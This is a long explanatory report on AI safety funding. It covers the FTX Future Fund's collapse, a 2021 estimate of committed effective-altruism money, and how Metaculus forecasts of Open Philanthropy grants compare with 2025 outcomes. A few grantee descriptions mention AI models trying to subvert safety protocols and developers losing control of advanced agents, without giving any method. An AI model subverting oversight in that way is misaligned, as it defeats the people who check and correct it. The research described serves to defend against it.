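# The FTX Future Fund collapse and the track record of AI safety funding forecasts

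## Who funds AI safety and how a funding forecast can be checked

The FTX Future Fund made grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including the safe development of artificial intelligence. It opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which funded it, collapsed. Since 2021, researchers, forecasters and funders have repeatedly published estimates of how much philanthropic money would go to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. A handful of people supply most of that money, so a change in one donor's wealth or plans can make a forecast for the whole field wrong.

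### What the money pays for

Cari Tuna, one of the field's largest donors, described the purposes of the grants in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* as finding out what advanced AI systems can do, developing safeguards against the worst risks, and training people to work on both. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists grants to Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators use on new models before release, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on computing power and model trends. Other grants supported Redwood Research, which designs safety protocols meant to hold even when a model tries to subvert them, MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, whose courses had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025.

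AI companies also pay for safety work. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimated that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is rough because it relies on guessed team sizes and typical salaries. Companies have weak reasons, however, to pay for scrutiny of themselves. Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that the rewards for a more capable system come quickly and go to the company that built it, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on others.

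This is why donations to groups outside the companies matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use large amounts of free model access. It says independent funding is crucial to its choice of research and to the accuracy of its results. Policy groups have a related concern, since a right-of-center group benefits from identifiably right-of-center funders and a European group benefits from European ones. According to Coefficient Giving, many grantees also want no single source to supply half or more of their budget.

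### The donors and their grantmakers

Good Ventures is the foundation of Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. They started it in 2011, and it has given away more than $5 billion across all causes. It has no staff of its own and relies mainly on Open Philanthropy to choose its grants. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It also advises other donors, and it funds about a dozen causes, including AI safety. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the total it directed in 2025 at over $1 billion.

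The FTX Foundation was the charitable arm of FTX's founders and senior staff. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange, supplied most of its money, and FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) also credited major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Bankman-Fried had set out at 20 to earn as much as he could so he could give it away, an idea from effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Nick Beckstead and a small team ran the Future Fund, a programme of the foundation.

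Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which long distributed money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, but Coefficient Giving is much larger than the others. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest that the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, gives 2025 figures for eight funders. They total about $566 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 per cent of that, though some money may be counted in more than one funder's total.

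### From a share price to a salary

Take one imaginary dollar of a technology founder's shares, and suppose that the founder would like it to pay for AI safety research.

The funding depends on the market value of a founder's holdings, and a dollar of that value today may be worth forty cents or three dollars next year. Outsiders also disagree about how much a founder is worth today. In November 2022, Moskovitz wrote in a post reproduced in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* that the Forbes estimate of his wealth was about half of Bloomberg's. He thought Bloomberg's was close, but it left out about $3 billion already in foundations.

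The founder then pledges to give money away. Tuna and Moskovitz, for example, have both signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth (Carbonara, 2025, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*). Such promises usually have no legal force and need not name a year or a cause. According to Coefficient Giving, three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires have given away less than 5 per cent of their wealth, and many who have announced philanthropic intentions are not on track to meet them. A donor who keeps the promise may still prefer malaria prevention to AI safety. By McAleese's count, only about 12 per cent of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given went to AI safety.

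A grant commitment promises money to a named recipient. Somebody first has to find that recipient, examine the plan and approve the sum, and few people do this work. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* named staff time as the main limit on the organisation's impact, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same point in its title. Some announced money never becomes a grant. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the plan seems not to have materialised and is no longer on the fund's website.

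Disbursement happens when the money reaches the recipient's bank account, which can be long after the funder commits it. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. A funder can change its mind or go bankrupt before it pays. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a recipient that had already received an earlier, separate grant.

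Finally, the recipient has to spend the dollar on something useful. Organisations need time to hire and plan, which is why Coefficient Giving considers money received today worth more than money arriving in two years. A shortage of suitable people and projects produces what EA writers call a funding overhang, meaning more money than anyone can use well. If the funder goes bankrupt, its estate may also demand the money back, which is known as a clawback.

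Funding totals can also count the same money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, got about 40 per cent of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. Anyone who adds the two funders' grants together needs to subtract the overlap, as McAleese did.

### Stock and flow

Stock is the wealth that donors are expected to give eventually, and flow is what they grant or spend in a year. Estimates of stock usually rest on committed funds, meaning wealth that donors have said they will give away, valued at current prices. In July 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* put the whole EA movement's committed funds at around $46 billion and its yearly donations at around $420 million. The payout rate, the share of committed funds donated in a year, was therefore about 1 per cent. In *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk from later that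 year, 80,000 Hours warned that such stock figures could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

Suppose, though, that somebody knows the stock exactly. To forecast the money for AI safety, that person needs two more numbers:

flow to AI safety = stock × payout rate × share of giving that goes to AI safety

Here is a forecast made with small invented numbers, followed by two ways in which the year might turn out.

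| | Stock | Payout rate | AI safety's share | Flow to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $100 | 5% | 20% | $1.00 |
| Donors wait | $100 | 1% | 20% | $0.20 |
| Shares halve, donors hurry | $50 | 8% | 50% | $2.00 |

If donors wait, the forecaster is exactly right about the stock but wrong about the flow by a factor of five. If the shares lose half their value and donors give sooner, the forecaster has overestimated the stock by a factor of two, yet twice the expected money arrives. This is because the errors multiply (0.5 × 1.6 × 2.5 = 2), where 0.5 is for the smaller stock, 1.6 for the faster payout and 2.5 for the larger fraction.

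An estimate of how much money donors hold is therefore weak evidence of how much they will give in any single year. If donors who give away 1 per cent a year decide to give 5 per cent, funding rises fivefold even if the share price doesn't change. That decision depends on a few people's views about how urgent the work is and how good the available projects are, which can't be learned from stock market data.

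### Scoring a forecast

The simplest check is to divide the outcome by the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, 2 means twice the predicted money arrived, and 0.5 means half of it did. Ratios are better than dollar gaps for comparing forecasts of very different sizes, because a $50 million miss is large for a forecast of $60 million but small for one of $1 billion.

The ratio of the outcome to the forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so better forecasts include percentiles. The 25th percentile is the value below which the forecaster puts a quarter of the probability, and the 50th is the median. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, 17 forecasters answered *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant in 2030?* Their combined forecast had a 25th percentile of $580 million, a median of $1.06 billion and a 75th percentile of $1.87 billion.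 If the true figure is $1.6 billion, it will be about 1.5 times the median but still within the middle half of the distribution, where outcomes should fall half the time. If the 75th percentile had been $1.2 billion, the ratio would be the same, but the forecast would look much worse because the outcome would fall outside that range.

This kind of check has limits. The scale of that question stopped at $2 billion, with 22.6 per cent of the probability above it, so outcomes of $3 billion and $30 billion would get the same score. A single outcome beyond the 90th percentile also proves little, since one in ten should land there. More questions help only if they are reasonably independent. *Predicting Open Phil Grants* presented Charles Dillon's series for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which asked separately about global health, biosecurity and criminal justice, but all the questions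 concerned one grantmaker with one main source of money. If Tuna and Moskovitz decided to give faster, several answers would rise together.

The remaining check is whether the forecast and the outcome count the same thing, and many comparisons may fail it. In *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources, 2025 and 2030*, Dillon explains that he concentrated on Open Philanthropy because he wanted questions that somebody could reliably score. This was sensible, but even a perfect forecast of one funder's grants can mislead about the field. Grants, commitments and disbursements are also different quantities, so comparing a forecast of one with a total of another doesn't test the forecast.

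### Three counting problems

**Shifting definitions.** McAleese counted work on risks from advanced AI, existential risks above all, and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme takes in biological defence and AI's impact on young people, and Manifund includes it in its AI safety table with an expected $250 million for 2026. Even one funder in one year has no single total. For 2025 Coefficient Giving's public database lists $324.3 million under its main AI fund, while the organisation itself reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund adds a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, and arrives at $409 million. A forecaster who had predicted $350 million would have a ratio of 0.93, 1.00 or 1.17, depending on the total chosen. (Grants missing from the database may explain part of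 the spread.)

**A grants database counts a multi-year grant in a single year.** In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI, an AI safety research centre, $11 million over five years. The whole sum counts towards 2021 and nothing counts towards the following four years, although even spending would be $2.2 million a year. Larger grants distort yearly totals more. Coefficient Giving's recent renewal for Epoch AI is $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. A forecast for a given year can succeed or fail on whether the funder signs one such grant in December or January.

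**Unpublished grants.** As of 1 November 2026, Manifund could not find three large grants in Coefficient Giving's database, though the grantmaker had announced them. They were $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. They total at least $240 million, about as much as the database then listed under the main AI fund for 2026. Published entries also change. Over two weeks in September 2026, the catastrophic-risk fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because grants were re-dated or reclassified.

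This last habit can affect how a forecasting question resolves, meaning how it is settled under its written rule. Metaculus (2021) opened its question on Open Philanthropy's AI-risk grants in 2025 on 5 July 2021 and scheduled it to resolve on 1 January 2026. A count of the 2025 grants taken from the database that day can differ from one taken ten months later.

### The episodes

- **July 2021:** 80,000 Hours estimates the stock of money committed to effective altruism.
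- **July 2021:** Metaculus opens Dillon's questions on Open Philanthropy's grants in 2025 and 2030.
- **February 2022:** The Future Fund announces how much it plans to give in its first year.
- **November 2022:** FTX goes bankrupt, and grantees and other funders have to revise their plans.
- **2023–2024:** Analysts estimate the field's yearly funding and forecast its course after FTX.
- **2025–2026:** Good Ventures speeds up its giving, and Coefficient Giving sets targets for AI grants.
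- **2025–2026:** Forecasters estimate future donations from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

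## The 2021 estimate of $46 billion in committed funds

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, added up the money donors had committed to effective altruism and got $46.1 billion. He wanted to know whether funding was growing faster than the number of people able to use it, because the answer affected which careers his organisation should recommend.

The $46 billion covers every cause the movement supports, and AI safety was a small part of it. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) reports a breakdown of yearly giving that Todd made the same summer, with 44 per cent going to global health and 10 per cent to risks from AI. Todd thought the movement was giving about $420 million a year, so AI's share would have been about $42 million.

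### How Todd reached the total

| Donors | Committed, $ billion | Todd's basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's $25 billion |
| FTX team | 16.5 | Forbes estimates and a July 2021 funding round |
| GiveWell donors other than Good Ventures | 3.3 | $100 million a year, discounted at 4% |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Rough guess |
| Founders Pledge | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
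| Giving What We Can | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, 80% of it assumed lost to dropouts |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| **Total** | **46.1** | "Could easily be off by $10 billion" |

(Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can collect promises to donate, from entrepreneurs and from the general public respectively.)

For the Good Ventures entry, Todd took Forbes's $25 billion estimate of Moskovitz's fortune and assumed that 90 per cent of it would go to the movement's causes.

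In April 2021 Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth at about $9 billion. In July private investors bought into FTX at a valuation of $18 billion, which Forbes estimated added $7.9 billion to his fortune, bringing it to $16.2 billion. Todd entered $16.5 billion for the FTX team and noted that other founders of FTX and of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, also intended to donate.

A funding round sets a price for the few shares that investors buy, and the valuation applies that price to all the others. Todd saw that because the founders held most of the equity, the price would probably crash if they tried to sell a large part of it. In October 2022 remarks to the New York Times, quoted by Inside Philanthropy, Bankman-Fried said he wasn't liquid enough for an endowment to make sense.

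Todd also discounted some promises much more heavily than others. He wrote off four-fifths of the Giving What We Can pledges and a tenth of Moskovitz's wealth. The FTX entry, however, is slightly larger than Bankman-Fried's entire estimated fortune, so the newest and most volatile of the large holdings got no discount. Halving it to allow for the difficulty of selling would have reduced the total to about $38 billion.

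The smaller entries are also not fully explained. A steady $100 million a year, discounted at 4 per cent for ever, is worth $2.5 billion, not $3.3 billion, so Todd must have assumed some growth or used a lower rate. The difference has little effect on the total, because the two large entries make up 85 per cent of it.

### Growth and yearly giving

Todd guessed that committed funds were around $10 billion in 2015, which implies 4.6-fold growth by 2021. He gave this as 37 per cent a year over five years, but the period from 2015 to July 2021 is closer to six years, which makes the rate about 29 per cent. FTX did not exist in 2015, and its founders accounted for $16.5 billion of the $36 billion increase. Without them, the total would have roughly tripled, growing by about 20 per cent a year.

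Giving had grown more slowly, from perhaps $160 million in 2015 to $420 million, or 21 per cent a year. About 60 per cent of the $420 million came through Open Philanthropy, 20 per cent through GiveWell's other donors and 20 per cent from everybody else. 80,000 Hours cites a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, where the median answer was that donors should give 3 per cent of their capital a year. They were actually giving about 1 per cent. Three per cent of $46.1 billion would be nearly $1.4 billion. Todd took the gap as an argument, though a fairly weak one, for giving sooner.

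The 1 per cent figure divides an older estimate of annual spending by a newer estimate of committed funds. Todd estimated the $420 million in early 2020, using an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, and the committed funds had grown greatly since then. According to Inside Philanthropy, GiveWell alone directed $529 million to its recommended charities in 2021. The payout rate that year was therefore probably above 1 per cent, and the shortfall against the 3 per cent target smaller than it looked.

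Todd still thought the stock of committed funds was the best single measure of the movement's growth. Donors might have good reasons to wait, such as learning more about where to give, training grantmakers or earning investment returns. These reasons hold only if the money is still there when the donors are ready to give.

### The overhang and its arithmetic

To show how money could outrun people, Todd worked through an example with what he called "semi-made-up numbers".

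| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| People in the movement | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| **Overhang per year** | **$125 million** | **$775 million** |

The 2 per cent is how much of a portfolio, held mostly in stocks, Todd thought donors could withdraw each year indefinitely without shrinking it. If they planned to spend all the money over 30 years instead, they could withdraw 3 to 4 per cent a year, which would make the overhang even larger.

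He also tried valuing the people directly. If a year of one person's work is worth $50,000 to $500,000 and the average career has 20 years left, each person is worth $1 million to $10 million. The total for 7,400 people is then $7.4 billion to $74 billion. His central guess was around $20 billion, compared with nearly $50 billion in funds. He noted that economists normally value human capital above physical capital in the economy as a whole, so effective altruism was probably the reverse.

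The example has a more serious weakness than its round numbers. It counts the money committed to all causes, including global health, which was receiving the largest share of the grants. Todd's claim was about "longtermist" causes, meaning those aimed at the long-run future, such as AI safety, and about "meta" work, meaning efforts to build the movement itself. He said the overhang was less obvious in global health.

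The cost side of the calculation includes only the salaries of people in the movement. It leaves out mosquito nets, computing, and researchers outside the movement, although Todd pointed out that donors could employ outsiders. With these costs excluded, the overhang for 7,500 people disappears only if committed funds fall to $11.25 billion, less than a quarter of his estimate.

### The career advice and the caveats

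Todd concluded from the overhang that the movement needed people who could spend money well: researchers with ideas for large projects, founders and managers to run them, and grantmakers to choose among them. He typically valued one more well-suited person in such a role at more than $3 million a year in extra donations, and often at more than $10 million. For supporting roles, his range was $400,000 to $4 million.

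80,000 Hours also became less enthusiastic about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. It called the success of FTX "arguably a huge vindication" of the idea but concluded that an additional donor was worth less than before because so much more money was available. Todd encouraged people early in their careers to consider other options first, and people already earning to give to seriously consider switching, especially if they had little chance of an outcome like a successful startup. He still saw a case for earning to give because medium-sized donors could find projects too small for Open Philanthropy, causes such as global health still needed money, and a donor could invest now and give once the overhang had shrunk.

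Todd called the figures extremely rough and mostly off the top of his head, and he asked people to treat the post more like notes from a podcast than a researched article. He warned that a market crash or a stronger rival could easily wipe out 80 per cent of FTX's value, and he thought a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term.

More than fifteen months before FTX collapsed, he also sensibly advised donors who invest to prefer assets that didn't move with other donors' holdings. He judged FTX equity to be about five times as volatile as Facebook stock. FTX made up 42 per cent of the combined value of the two large entries, but almost 80 per cent of their risk if one treats the Good Ventures money as Facebook stock and weights the entries by volatility.

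An 80 per cent fall in FTX would have removed $13.2 billion, but his example would still have shown an overhang of about $510 million a year, four times the 2015 figure. In that narrow sense, his conclusion held despite the caveat, but mainly because so little could have overturned the example.

The career advice is harder to defend. If the movement's money was too concentrated in FTX and Facebook, a new donor with an ordinary salary was useful for the same reason as an uncorrelated share, since the salary would still be there after a crash in cryptocurrencies. Todd applied this reasoning to investors' portfolios but not to who should become a donor. His suggestion that donors save until the overhang shrank comes close, but he offered it as an exception for people who stayed in earning to give, and his general advice was to look elsewhere. He also based advice about careers, which last decades,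 partly on a company valuation from the same month.

### From the October 2021 talk to August 2022

By October 2021, when Todd presented the estimate at a conference in London, Forbes had raised its estimate of Bankman-Fried's fortune to more than $20 billion. Todd widened his stated error from $10 billion to a factor of five either way, or about $9 billion to $230 billion. At the low end of that range, his own example would no longer show an overhang. He still went on to ask the audience, "$46 billion — what should we be doing in response to this?"

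In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he responded by urging people to be more ambitious. He wanted "megaprojects" that could spend $100 million a year well, and he again urged people earning to give to apply for other roles. He said that one of about 1,000 committed members had become the world's richest person under 30, and called these "pretty good odds". But he had picked the case because it succeeded, and a single success is weak evidence of the odds for the next person who tries. He did tell people to limit their downsides before aiming high.

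Todd also said that using the term "funding overhang" was probably a mistake, because it suggested that grants were easy to get. He explained that plenty of money was available for projects that met the funders' bar, but that the bar was high.

In *EA and the current funding situation* (May 2022), William MacAskill, the philosopher who had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give, put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and cautioned that crypto assets are volatile and hard to value. In July 2022, Roman Ugarte's *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* used Todd's method with updated figures. Moskovitz's wealth had dropped and FTX-related money had grown, so the total came to $43 billion, plus or minus $15 billion. Ugarte expected donors to give about $600 million a year for the next few years, or 1.4 per cent of the total. He drew much the same lesson, that people who didn't expect to become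 very rich could probably help more with their time than with their money.

In the same month, Giving What We Can (2022) reported in its newsletter that GiveWell no longer expected to have enough money that year for all the cost-effective grants it had found, and Todd's *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (2022) observed that the overhang people had talked about a year earlier "seems to have gone away". Todd thought the word "overhang" was misleading, because extra money always helps, though it helps less as it accumulates. He preferred to talk about the bar, the cost-effectiveness at which a project is worth funding. In his rough units, the bar for longtermist projects had fallen from 10 in 2015 to 2, and had since risen to 3. On this view, the market decline had reversed only a little of the earlier fall, and most career decisions did not need to change.

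In *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) defended a version of the term that compares the flow of people arriving to do projects with the flow of money arriving to fund them. This is a better starting point than Todd's original example, which compared the cost of salaries with income that donors could have drawn from their wealth but mostly weren't giving away.

A commenter on Todd's post complained that 80,000 Hours had a habit of popularising a simple idea and later telling people they had taken it too far. Todd partly agreed and named earning to give as the earliest and most damaging case, but he didn't think anybody had taken the wrong career because of the overhang. He offered no survey or count to support that. In August 2022 he added a link to a brief update at the top of the original post but left its $46.1 billion table in place.

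### What became of the estimate and its forecasts

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Sempere (2022) estimated that month that the movement's funds had peaked at close to $50 billion. Moskovitz's wealth had also fallen. Inside Philanthropy put it at $12 billion, down from $21 billion a year earlier, excluding about $3 billion in foundations. Entering the $12 billion and $3 billion in Todd's table, setting FTX to zero and leaving the other rows unchanged gives a total of about $21 billion, or 45 per cent of the original.

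That is far outside both Todd's original margin of $10 billion and Ugarte's of $15 billion. The margins covered only uncertainty about the donors' wealth at the time, not later changes in its value. But Todd had presented the figure as money committed "going forward", and people repeated it without his warnings. After the collapse, a Washington Post article said the movement had previously had "access to an estimated $46 billion in funding".

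Even with funds at $21 billion, Todd's example would give an overhang of about $195 million a year, more than in 2015. That would not have matched the experience of grantees who had just lost a major funder. His other method fits their situation better, because around $20 billion of labour against $21 billion of funds would have put people and money roughly in balance.

Todd also made several forecasts in the July 2021 post, mostly without exact dates. He expected Moskovitz and Tuna to reach about $1 billion a year "fairly soon" because they wanted to give away nearly everything in their lifetimes. He also cited a Metaculus forecast that their giving would exceed that level by 2030. In November 2022, Inside Philanthropy estimated that they were disbursing about $700 million a year, but it probably counted much of the money twice by adding Good Ventures' giving to Open Philanthropy's. By 2025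 the renamed Coefficient Giving was directing over $1 billion, some of it from other donors. Todd was right about the direction and size, and four years is a reasonable reading of "fairly soon", although the phrase is too vague to score.

Todd mentioned in passing in the post that $4 billion a year would be three times what he expected the whole movement to give in five to ten years, which implies about $1.3 billion a year at some point between 2026 and 2031. With one grantmaker already above $1 billion in 2025, this forecast now looks more likely to be too low than too high. Annual giving more than doubled even though committed funds fell by more than half within sixteen months of the post.

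His forecast of giving by FTX's founders was less accurate. They had been giving only millions of dollars a year, and he expected their giving to stay low for a while because their wealth was hard to sell and they had no foundation. Seven months later they launched the Future Fund, which gave away more than $190 million before it closed, according to Inside Philanthropy's count.

Todd thought it more likely than not that another donor giving about $100 million a year, with perhaps $20 billion to give eventually, would join in the coming years. He knew of at least one candidate but did not name them. FTX doesn't count because it was already in his table. In AI safety alone, Manifund's figures for 2025 leave about $158 million for the seven funders other than Coefficient Giving, so at most one of them could have given $100 million. The OpenAI Foundation has since paid out nearly $200 million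 across its programmes, but its money comes from a stake in a company, not from a new donor to the movement. The forecast has therefore not clearly come true so far. Its more important error was that it put no number on the chance that an existing donor would drop out, though it allowed for a new one who would increase committed funds by 40 per cent.

Finally, Todd expected the overhang to last at least five years, until July 2026, and thought it would probably remain big for ten, but it lasted little more than one. On 10 November 2022, Holden Karnofsky, the co-head of Open Philanthropy, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would raise the bar for its giving, even though none of its own funds were invested in FTX. Todd's diagnosis of what was scarce has held up better than his forecast. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving again named staff time as the main limit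 on its work, and experienced grantmakers are one of the three groups Todd had said the movement needed most.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours said in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it would leave the 2021 post online for transparency, and it later removed its links to the Future Fund. It made larger changes in May 2023. 80,000 Hours (2023) regretted presenting Bankman-Fried as a positive example of earning to give and now used him as a negative one. It added warnings about harm and corruption, became more sceptical of attempts to earn enormous sums for charity, and began to vet its case studies more carefully.

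80,000 Hours cited the supply of money for only one of the listed changes. It moved founding a new project out of its "priority paths", partly because funding had changed after FTX and partly because so many new projects had already appeared. This reversed part of the 2021 advice, since founders were supposed to be among the people the overhang had made most valuable. The changes to earning to give concerned the character of the donor and the risks of the job. In the list, 80,000 Hours didn't revisit the claim that an extra donor had become less valuable, although that claim had depended on money that no longer existed.

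## The 2021 Metaculus forecasts of Open Philanthropy's grants

Todd had estimated how much wealth donors would eventually give away. That same summer, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, asked forecasters how much Open Philanthropy would grant in 2025 and in 2030. Each forecast had a date and a set of percentiles, so the 2025 forecasts are much easier to check than Todd's "fairly soon".

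### How the questions worked

Dillon, who posts on Metaculus as Charles, asked about Open Philanthropy's total grants in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant in 2025* (Charles, 2021). He also wrote separate questions for six causes: AI risk, biosecurity, animal welfare, global health, scientific research and criminal justice reform. Each had a version for 2025 and another for 2030.

Open Philanthropy had granted about $280 million a year in 2019 and 2020, just over 1 per cent of Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune at 2021 prices. The couple intended to give it away during their lifetimes, so the grants would have to become much larger at some point. Dillon wanted to estimate when. He thought the answer would help people decide whether to earn money for a cause or work on it directly, whether to donate now or later, and whether a field would have enough funding to support a career. Todd was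 advising people on much the same decisions.

Forecasters answer this kind of question by drawing a probability curve over a range of dollar amounts, and Metaculus combines their curves into one. For AI, the range was $10 million to $1 billion.

Dillon asked about single years to keep the questions simple. A reader suggested asking for the average from 2025 to 2030, because yearly totals vary a lot. Open Philanthropy's AI grants, for example, fell from $63 million in 2019 to $15 million in 2020. Dillon replied that the uncertainty about the long-run level was already so large that yearly swings would add little to it. Another reader opposed adding many more questions, because each one would take some of forecasters' limited time away from the others.

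Even without the extra questions, few people took part. Six weeks after Dillon announced the series, *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources, 2025 and 2030* counted 16 forecasters on the 2025 total, 10 on AI risk in 2025 and 7 on AI risk in 2030. Each count included Dillon. A typical numerical question on Metaculus in 2019 and 2020 had 38 forecasters.

### What the forecasters expected

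These are the combined forecasts from Dillon's 2021 analysis, in millions of dollars.

| | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2025 | 205 | 318 | 489 | 894 | 1,450 |
| Total, 2030 | 130 | 469 | 906 | 1,640 | over 2,000 |
| AI risk, 2025 | 18 | 35 | 64 | 118 | 220 |
| AI risk, 2030 | under 10 | 10 | 39 | 145 | 405 |

The forecasters expected Open Philanthropy's total to grow by about 70 per cent between 2019–20 and 2025, and by a further 85 per cent by 2030. Even the 2030 median of $906 million was less than a 4 per cent return would yield on Moskovitz's wealth, which Forbes then put at $24.3 billion. Dillon inferred that forecasters did not expect the couple to start using up their fortune before the 2030s. He had also asked when Good Ventures would first donate 5 per cent of Moskovitz's wealth in a single year, and 15 forecasters gave a median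 of 2036. Together they gave at least a 25 per cent chance that it would happen after 2040 or never.

The forecasters expected hardly any growth in AI grants. The 2025 median of $64 million was about what Open Philanthropy had granted in 2019, and it put AI fourth among the six causes, behind scientific research at $160 million, global health at $129 million and animal welfare at $112 million. The 2030 median was lower, at $39 million, which equalled the average of the 2019 and 2020 grants.

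Forecasters also gave a 23 per cent chance that AI grants in 2030 would be below $10 million. The 2020 figure had been only $5 million above that, so the forecast was less strange than it looks now. Dillon concluded that forecasters thought AI risk might no longer be a central cause for Open Philanthropy by 2030. He said this could matter to cautious people planning a long career in the field, though he expected most of them to build skills that would get them jobs elsewhere.

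Dillon was surprised by the flat forecast for AI and thought the medians looked low. He was more comfortable with the width of the range. The 25th and 75th percentiles for 2030 were $10 million and $145 million, almost a factor of 15 apart and wider than for any other cause. The forecasters allowed for a boom in AI funding but thought it much more likely by 2030 than by 2025.

### The forecasts and the 2025 grants

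The official answers to the 2025 questions depend on what the grants database lists at the time of the count, but Coefficient Giving's own totals are precise enough to judge forecasts made four years ahead.

Berger said that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. This is slightly more than twice the median forecast of $489 million and falls between the 75th and 90th percentiles. The forecasters had given a total above $1 billion a 20 per cent chance, so this result is little evidence against the forecast.

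When Dillon wrote the question, nearly all of Open Philanthropy's grant money came from Good Ventures, but more than $200 million of the 2025 money came from other donors. Excluding those donors leaves about $800 million, which is 1.6 times the median and a little below the 75th percentile. The forecast looks reasonable with or without them.

The AI forecast looks much worse. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is 5.5 times the median and above the 90th percentile of $220 million. The $324.3 million that Manifund found under the main AI fund in the public database is 5.1 times the median. If the forecast curve kept rising above the 90th percentile as it did between the 75th and 90th, the forecasters gave a 4 or 5 per cent chance to an outcome this high.

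The forecast would look somewhat more accurate under a narrower definition of AI safety. Counting only technical research would put the outcome below the 90th percentile if that research made up less than about 63 per cent of the $351 million, and below the 75th if it made up less than about a third. But Dillon took his figures for 2019 and 2020 from the whole AI category in the grants database, so one of the broader totals is probably the fairer comparison.

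The median forecast for AI grants was too low by a factor of about 5.5 because two smaller errors multiplied (2.0 × 2.7 ≈ 5.5). Open Philanthropy's total grants were twice as large as expected, and AI got about 35 per cent of them, compared with the 13 per cent or so that the median forecasts implied. The forecasters were more wrong about which causes the money would go to than about how much there would be. Applying the forecast share to the actual 2025 total would have given about $130 million for AI, still far too little.

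Open Philanthropy's AI grants had already returned to their 2019 level by the end of 2021. Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021), a separate question about AI grants in that year alone, resolved at $64.1 million. The median forecast for 2025 had been within a few hundred thousand dollars of that. In effect, the forecasters had predicted that AI grants would not grow over those four years, even though they expected Open Philanthropy as a whole to expand.

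### How little the forecasts moved by 2025

Both questions stayed open until 31 May 2025, so forecasters could revise their answers until five months into the year they were predicting. The median forecasts hardly changed.

| | 2021 analysis | Early 2025 | At closing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2025 | 489 | 606 | 587 | over 1,000 |
| AI risk, 2025 | 64 | 65 | 75.5 | 351 |

In early 2025, Metaculus had 22 forecasters on Open Philanthropy's total grants for the year, and the 75th percentile was almost exactly $1 billion. Two more people joined before the question closed, and the median fell slightly, further from the eventual outcome. Berger reported that giving rose by more than 50 per cent in 2025, which implies a 2024 total of around $650 million. The forecasters had predicted roughly the same total for 2025 as for 2024.

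The forecasters were predicting a sharp fall in AI grants, whether or not they realised it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to the same three areas that received $351 million in 2025. Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021) closed with a median of $75.5 million and a 75th percentile of $119 million, so forecasters put more than three-quarters of the probability on a total below the previous year's $168 million.

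This late forecast is harder to defend than the one from 2021, when nobody outside a small circle could have known how Good Ventures' plans would change. By May 2025 much of the change had already happened, and forecasters could have looked up many of the 2024 grants in a public database. They would have had to add up the grants themselves, because Coefficient Giving didn't publish the $168 million figure until September 2026, and the database was probably incomplete.

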